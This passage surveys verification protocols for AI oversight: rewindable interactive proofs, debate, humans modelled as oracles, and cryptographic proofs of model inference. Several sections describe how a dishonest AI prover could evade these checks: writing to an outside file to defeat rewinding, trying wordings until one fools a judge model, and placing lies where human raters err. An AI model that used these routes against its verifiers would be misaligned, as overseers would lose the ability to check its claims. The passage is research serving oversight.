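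The prover finds a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the computation's queries to the oracle O, and a polynomial F that gives the answers, so that F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z. It commits to both polynomials in a way that lets it later prove their values at any point, and proves that the computation gives the claimed output with these queries and answers. The verifier then picks a random field element u, asks for G(u) and F(u), and queries O at G(u). It accepts if the result is F(u).

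In the parity example, we can number the eight strings from 1 to 8, so G(z) = z. O is then the polynomial of degree at most 7 with values 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 at these numbers. If the prover claims that the last answer is 0, it needs a different polynomial F. If the commitment also limits F to degree at most 7, F and O can agree on at most 7 of the 101 field elements, so one query at a random field element exposes the lie with probability at least 94/101, or about 93%. A query about a random one of the eight strings would expose it with probability 1/8. In the actual protocol, the field is so large that the chance of missing a lie is negligible.

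Aaronson and Wigderson's result also requires a low-degree extension, but it covers all of PSPACE and holds against provers with unlimited computing power. The honest prover in their protocol may need exponential time. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the honest prover runs in polynomial time, but the verifier has to rely on cryptography.

The table shows the resources that each of the four protocols uses. It omits logarithmic factors, the length of a query, and factors that depend on how certain the verifier wants to be. The input has length n, and the computation is a circuit of depth D that makes ℓ oracle queries in d stages.

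| Protocol | Verifier's time | Oracle questions | Rounds | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one stage of questions | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D | None |
| Robust, d stages of questions | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD | None |
| Robust, commit and sample | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant | Collision-resistant hash function |
| Low-degree oracle | n | 1 | log n | Hardness of SIS, a lattice problem |

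Without cryptography, the verifier asks few questions but may have to do much other work. If the computation asks a billion questions and ε = 5%, the term εℓD is about 50 million times the circuit's depth. The verifier can reduce this term by assuming less robustness than the computation has (a smaller ε), but it must then ask more questions. If the computation asks 2³⁰ questions and ε = 2⁻¹⁵, both εℓ and 1/ε are about 33,000.

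### Restoring a saved model

Guan and colleagues avoid both the cryptography and most of this extra work. They assume the prover is an AI model running on a machine the verifier controls, so the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later. They call a protocol that rewinds the prover in this way a rewindable interactive proof.

Restoring a saved state can replace the fingerprint in the commit-and-sample protocol. The verifier saves the model's state just after the model has computed its record, then asks for entry 317. It then restores the saved state and asks for entry 52. The restored state contains nothing about the earlier question, so the model's answer depends only on that state and the current question. Its answers to all possible questions therefore form one fixed record, even if nobody writes it out. Cross-examination uses separate copies of Alice in the same way to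 fix the contents of a huge Sudoku.

The verifier must still check that this record leads to the claimed output. The prover therefore encodes the record and the value of every gate in the circuit so that any error spreads over many positions. With the recorded answers in place of the oracle gates, the circuit is ordinary, so the verifier can check it with algebraic methods such as sum-check. The verifier then picks random oracle gates, recovers their questions and answers from the encoding with the prover's help, and queries O to check the answers.

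In one run, a false claim can get through in three ways:

- The encoded computation is invalid, but the verifier accepts it. The probability is at most 1/12.
- The verifier recovers a wrong entry from a valid encoding. The probability is again at most 1/12.
- The encoding is valid and contains too many wrong oracle answers, but the random sample misses them all. The probability is at most 1/6 if the verifier samples (ln 6)/ε gates, which is 36 gates for ε = 5%.

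The total is at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol makes it as small as the verifier likes.

The theorem applies to every oracle and every circuit that is ε-robust on the given input, provided the oracle questions are short. The verifier reads the circuit once and stores a summary that it can reuse for other inputs. For each input, its time is roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, and it asks on the order of 1/ε questions. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the circuit, plus roughly 1/ε. The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

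Guan and colleagues are unsure whether oversight of AI should depend on cryptographic assumptions that AI may undermine. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that if correct would refute a well-known hypothesis about the difficulty of satisfiability problems. Another preprint uses these results to attack elliptic-curve cryptography. Whether or not the results hold up, a very capable prover is the kind of adversary most likely to find such attacks.

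The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. For example, a model that can write to an outside file could note that the verifier has already asked for entry 317, then read the note after its state is restored and adapt its next answer. A verifier checking an AI agent with internet access would have to cut off that access or restore everything the agent could have changed. The saved state must also include the model's source of randomness.

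Rewinding doesn't help with parity either. A prover that always pretends the same oracle answer is flipped doesn't need to remember anything.

Guan and colleagues show that rewindable proofs have the same power as proofs with several provers that can't communicate. But replacing rewinding with a second prover makes lies much harder to catch. The verifier asks one prover all its questions, then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the other prover. If the verifier in a rewindable proof asks 100 questions and rejects false claims with probability at least 2/3, the two-prover version guarantees a rejection probability of only 1/150.

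### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a classifier that predicts the digit from only six bright pixels of an image, and it's right about 59% of the time. The circuit queries the oracle on many random selections of six pixels from the same image and outputs whether a majority of the predictions match a proposed digit.

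The circuits had from 2⁸ to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle gates. To keep the chance of error to at most 2⁻⁴⁰, the verifier asked a median of about 76 questions, a number that hardly changed with circuit size. At the largest size, it asked about 840,000 times fewer questions than direct evaluation would have needed.

The number of questions stayed low because these circuits were very robust, with a median robustness between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. With the same sampling rule, a computation that tolerates only 5% wrong answers would need about 555 questions, and one that tolerates only 1% would need more than 2,800.

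For small circuits, the verifier took far longer than evaluating the circuit directly. It became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million oracle gates, and at the largest size it took 1.9 milliseconds, about an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These comparisons understate the possible savings, because the oracle's answers came from a table computed in advance. If each answer required running a large model or asking a person, the verifier would save time on much smaller circuits.

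A second experiment, without an oracle, used Flock, a recent proof system that checks batches of BLAKE3 hash computations. Flock makes the prover commit to its messages by hashing them. Guan and colleagues replaced that hashing with rewinding and kept the underlying proof. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. For the largest batch, the prover's time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

Some of this speedup comes from a lower security level. Someone trying to cheat Flock can make many attempts in private and send only a successful one, so Flock defaults to 128 bits of security. A rewindable prover gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it, so Guan and colleagues consider 40 bits sufficient. The lower security level lets them use a smaller field, which makes the arithmetic faster. The comparison is fair for a verifier who controls the prover's machine, but it doesn't isolate the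 time spent on hashing.

Guan and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept and list several limitations:

- They chose 50 images whose smallest circuits had a robustness of at least 1/8, so the results don't show that other images or more complex tasks are robust enough.
- A verifier could estimate a majority vote by sampling about as many answers itself, without any prover. The protocol is needed only when the circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.
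- The verifier's time grows roughly with the square root of the size of the computation, which is faster than in the theorem.
- The measurements treat saving and restoring the prover as free, although restoring a real model means copying its state, and the verifier restores it before every question.

The verifier also has to know how robust the computation is. In the MNIST experiment, the number of samples depended on the exact robustness of each circuit, which Guan and colleagues calculated from all the oracle's answers. A verifier limited to 76 questions can't do this, so it would have to assume a minimum robustness. If the actual robustness is below that minimum, the verifier may accept a false claim. Prover-estimator debate relies on a similar stability assumption, but there an unstable argument only makes it harder for an honest Alice to win.

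### A truthful opponent or a robust task

Chen and colleagues object that debate works only if the two models are equally able, both have an incentive to debate, and one of them is truthful. They find the last condition particularly concerning. Guan and colleagues add that assuming a truthful debater means assuming that one of the powerful models is on the verifier's side, but oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model.

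This objection is strongest when both debaters are copies of the same model. If the model has learned to hide a certain kind of flaw, Bob may leave it unmentioned for the same reason that Alice included it. But debate doesn't require Bob to be honest by nature. If the debaters must defend opposite answers, one of them defends the correct one, and debate then depends on whether that debater can find the error and tries to win. Training can reward Bob for exposing errors but can't guarantee that he will find them.

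Single-prover proofs replace this assumption about the models with the assumption that the task is robust. Chen and colleagues find robustness natural when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

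The opening example from doubly efficient debate, a long legal contract, isn't robust. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and one of them gives away the client's patents. A prover that claims the contract is sound has to lie about only that clause, and checking 40 clauses at random would catch the lie with probability 4%.

Asking several people about each clause doesn't solve this. If 101 people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, the computation uses 101,000 answers. The prover can change the verdict on the bad clause by altering at most 101 of them, or 0.1%. The verifier would need about 1,000 random checks to have a good chance of finding an altered answer, which is as many questions as asking one person about every clause. Using more people per clause doesn't raise the fraction the prover has to alter, because the total number of answers grows in proportion.

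Repetition protects the result against random mistakes, which are spread over all the clauses, but robustness also has to cover a prover that puts all its lies in one place. If the judgements are a black box, no single-prover proof can avoid this problem, because the claim that every clause is acceptable has the same form as the claim that O answers "no" to every string. The second claim is as hard to check as parity, by the flipping argument.

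The example of Guan and colleagues has the same weakness. A model reads hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company has broken, and a single memo could prove a violation. Both papers leave open how many realistic tasks are robust, and Chen and colleagues call this a question for experiments. Robustness is more plausible for a broad review of evidence, where many studies point the same way, than for a search for one disqualifying fact.

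In a debate about the contract, Bob can name the bad clause, so the judge needs to read only that one. This depends on Bob finding the clause and wanting to point it out. A single prover arguing that the contract is defective can also name the bad clause for the judge to read.

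## Is a human judge really an oracle?

When Bob names a bad clause in a contract, someone still has to read it and say whether it is acceptable. In the theorems, this person is modeled as an oracle. If people are not much like oracles, the difference between debate and algebraic proofs may matter less in practice than in theory.

### The relativization heuristic

In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team turned this description into the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that we can ask a person questions but can't write the person down as a circuit. Chen and colleagues take this rule as their starting point.

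The team called the rule a heuristic, partly because it hadn't defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result. It would welcome a counterexample, since methods that don't relativize are often more powerful. It also regards relativizing as necessary but not sufficient, because an oracle that everyone can query represents the limits of human judgement but not the limits of the debaters, and the debaters' limits make obfuscated arguments possible. The rule applies only when the judge is something like a person. With a stronger verifier, other techniques may work.

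The debate theorem holds for every oracle, so it holds for human judgement whatever its structure, as long as the judge's answers are consistent. The impossibility theorem for single provers covers only some oracles, including almost all random ones, and human judgement may not be among them.

### Wording and context

An oracle may answer two wordings of the same question differently, because they are different strings. But it must always give the same string the same answer, so anything else that influences the rater has to be part of the string. For example, a clause may look harmless until the rater sees how page 3 of the document defines one of its terms. If only some raters have seen that page, the same query can get different answers.

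Debaters can handle random answers by stating probabilities, but the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes that each answer is drawn independently. A rater who remembers her previous answer, or who gets careless after fifty clauses, violates this assumption.

It also matters who chooses the wording. If the machine M fixes every question word for word, neither debater can influence the wording. In practice, M would be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and a debater might write the summary that the rater reads. Suppose 70% of raters would approve a clause after reading Alice's summary and 40% after reading Bob's. In the formal model, both figures are correct answers to different questions, and nothing in the theorem determines which question to ask. Rephrasing the question and taking the majority answer, as Chen and colleagues suggest, helps if only a few wordings mislead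 people, but not if most mislead them in the same direction.

### Errors that both debaters know about

UK AISI describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones where we can rely on human judgement. The debate theorems address the reduction but assume that the judgement is reliable. They define the correct answer as whatever M outputs when O answers its questions, so if people are wrong about a question, the debate reproduces their mistake.

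Suppose raters think an exclusive, perpetual licence is much less drastic than a sale. Alice can then give away the client's patents by licensing them. Bob may understand what she has done, but when he points to the clause, the raters approve it.

Training could make such cases more common. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do alignment research, much of which has no clear criteria for success. They argue that optimization pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. They also doubt that existing forms of debate can combine correlated evidence properly. For example, if 40 studies use the same faulty questionnaire, a rater who judges each study separately won't see that they could all be wrong for the same reason.

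Experiments with human judges may have made the problem look smaller than it is. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols appeared to succeed. They found that the evaluators knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the success. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions, and he may replace the rater's answer to any marked question. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds whichever answers are wrong, up to a fraction ε.

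Bob's rule for rejecting answers would be far too long to write down, so the protocol saves a copy of Bob and asks it whether to reject a given answer, restoring the saved state after each question. This fixes the rule, just as rewinding fixes a prover's record. The judge can then test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too often.

The fraction ε depends on which questions we count. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters might end up asking only questions from that 1%, and the raters would then be wrong every time without violating the assumption. We could instead count only the questions that trained debaters ask, which we can observe, but we would still have to assume that people seldom get those wrong.

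In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time could answer some of them better. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful, then lower it slightly, which bases a safety parameter on usefulness. A further objection was that the questions relevant to any topic are a tiny fraction of all questions. If Bob knows the topic when he chooses his rule, he can mark all the relevant questions, and Alice loses unless she can prove her answer without the raters.

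### Human answers have structure

The model can also be too pessimistic. A random oracle's answers to different questions are independent, but someone who accepts a clause dated 1 March will almost certainly accept it with the date changed to 2 March.

Regularities in human judgment could help a verifier with a single prover. Suppose a contract's 1,000 clauses come in groups of 50 that differ only in names and dates, and we know that people judge all the clauses in a group alike. A prover that lies about one clause then has to lie about all 50, and 40 random checks would find a lie with probability about 87%. Low-degree polynomials similarly force a prover that lies about one value to lie about many others. But the clause that gives away the patents may be unlike any other clause, so the prover could lie about it alone.

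Chen and colleagues describe their protocol for low-degree oracles as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn, but they don't yet have a protocol for that case. If a model can learn to predict human answers accurately, though, using the model as the judge is more direct.

### A judge with known weights

A trained neural network consists of known numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of operations, so we can replace every oracle gate in a computation with a copy of the network. The result is an ordinary circuit, so the impossibility theorem no longer applies and algebraic proofs work again.

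*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes such a proof system for language models. Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of additions. Sable therefore proves the output of an integer-only version of the model with every rounding step fixed. A published fingerprint identifies the weights, and sum-check verifies the matrix multiplications.

The arithmetic uses a field of about 2.1 billion elements, and the random challenges come from a much larger extension of that field. The integers must stay small enough not to wrap around, because otherwise a false equation between integers could hold in the field. In the linear layers, for example, the sums stay below 2²⁹, or about 540 million.

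Some operations, such as exponentials, aren't polynomials. Sable stores their rounded values in a table and proves that every value the prover used is in it. To do this, it compares two sums at a random point Z. One sum contains 1/(Z − a) for each value a that the prover used. The other contains a similar fraction for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover claims to have used it. If a value isn't in the table, nothing in the second sum matches its fraction. The only exception is a wrong value used p times, where p is the size of the field, because its fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero in the field. Sable's largest proofs use hundreds of billions of values, far more than p, so it checks them in batches of at most 2³⁰.

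Proofs like this have become much faster to produce. Anthropic released its own system, FlashProve, in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) with the model Anthropic used. The table gives speeds calculated from Solberg's comparison with FlashProve and zkLLM, a system from 2024.

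| System | Parameters used per token | GPU | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | A100 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 16 billion | H100 | 110 | Yes |

The developers made these measurements themselves, on different hardware, and the systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely token after a text of 1,024 tokens. That would be too little for a chatbot but is enough for a judge that reads a page and answers "yes" or "no".

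Older estimates of proving time can be misleading. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That figure comes from multiplying the 803 seconds needed to prove one pass through the model by 2,000. But a single pass can cover a whole finished text, and in Solberg's table the 803 seconds cover 2,048 tokens.

Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, 50 times as long as computing them, and the proof costs about 6.4 cents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times for FlashProve, with each proof taking about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

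If a network judged 1,000 clauses of 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours on one GPU to prove the answers, and checking the proofs one by one would take about 4.7 hours. Running the network again would take only about two minutes of GPU time, so a verifier with the weights and the hardware would do better to rerun it. Proofs are more useful to someone who lacks either, or when one short proof can cover many judgements. Solberg has built the first parts of a system that compresses proofs by proving that the verifier would accept them.

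Other systems relax the requirements. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks random parts of a run. Committing to the run takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about how neural networks behave. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove the output of models as companies serve them, rather than of integer versions, by limiting the rounding error allowed in each operation.

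### What the proof leaves open

A proof of this kind shows that particular weights produced a particular answer. An auditor could use it to confirm that the model in use is the one outside evaluators tested, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes as technically feasible. The proof doesn't show that the model judges as people would. If the model approves the patents clause and people would reject it, the proof confirms only that the model approved it.

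A dishonest prover can look for such disagreements. Suppose each wording of the bad clause has a 0.1% chance of fooling the model, independently of the others. Among 10,000 wordings, at least one will almost certainly work, and a prover with a copy of the model can try them all without asking a person.

We can estimate how often the model and people disagree by asking both the same questions. If they agree on 1,000 random questions, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of such questions. But a prover that picks its own questions can concentrate on the ones where they disagree, just as the debaters could concentrate on questions that people get wrong.

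The test also has to use the version of the model that the proof covers. On a standard text collection, Solberg's integer version of one model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. For two other models, scores on two benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the originals' scores, so the effect is probably modest. But a judge's answer can depend on one token.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to extend proofs to training. For a text of 512 tokens, its proving time rises from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proofs of training could in principle show which human ratings a developer used to train a judge. People would still have to check whether the judge learned the right lesson from those ratings.

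### Real answers and predicted answers

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposal, human raters answer the judge's queries only during training. With one query per debate, 100,000 debates require 100,000 human judgements. These answers come from a black box, so the heuristic applies.

After training, the only check on Alice is Bob, who relies on what he has learned about people. Since both debaters are now networks with known weights, a provider could use an algebraic proof to show that Bob, run with the published weights, read Alice's output and raised no objection. But the value of that proof would depend on how accurate Bob's predictions are, including on questions unlike any he saw in training.

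Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the judge's oracle to be flawed in practice, because developers usually train a model to imitate human judgement from a limited number of examples. They leave open whether debate still works when the oracle answers a limited set of queries wrongly, with those queries either arbitrary or random.

### Tasks with a formal definition

Some tasks need no human judge. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models in 2024. Chen and colleagues describe these models as answering a question and then proving to a verifier that the answer is correct. The method is for computations that already have interactive proofs.

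For example, a model might output 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, along with the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. These checks don't require any knowledge of the model's weights or how it found the answer.

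Soundness holds for every question, so the verifier has only a small probability of accepting a wrong answer, even from a model that has learned to cheat. The guarantee that the model can prove its correct answers is weaker, since it holds only on average over some distribution of questions. If training goes badly, the verifier rejects more answers but doesn't accept more false ones.

The same approach can check whether a program meets a formal specification, if that claim has an efficient proof. People still have to judge whether the specification describes what the users wanted.
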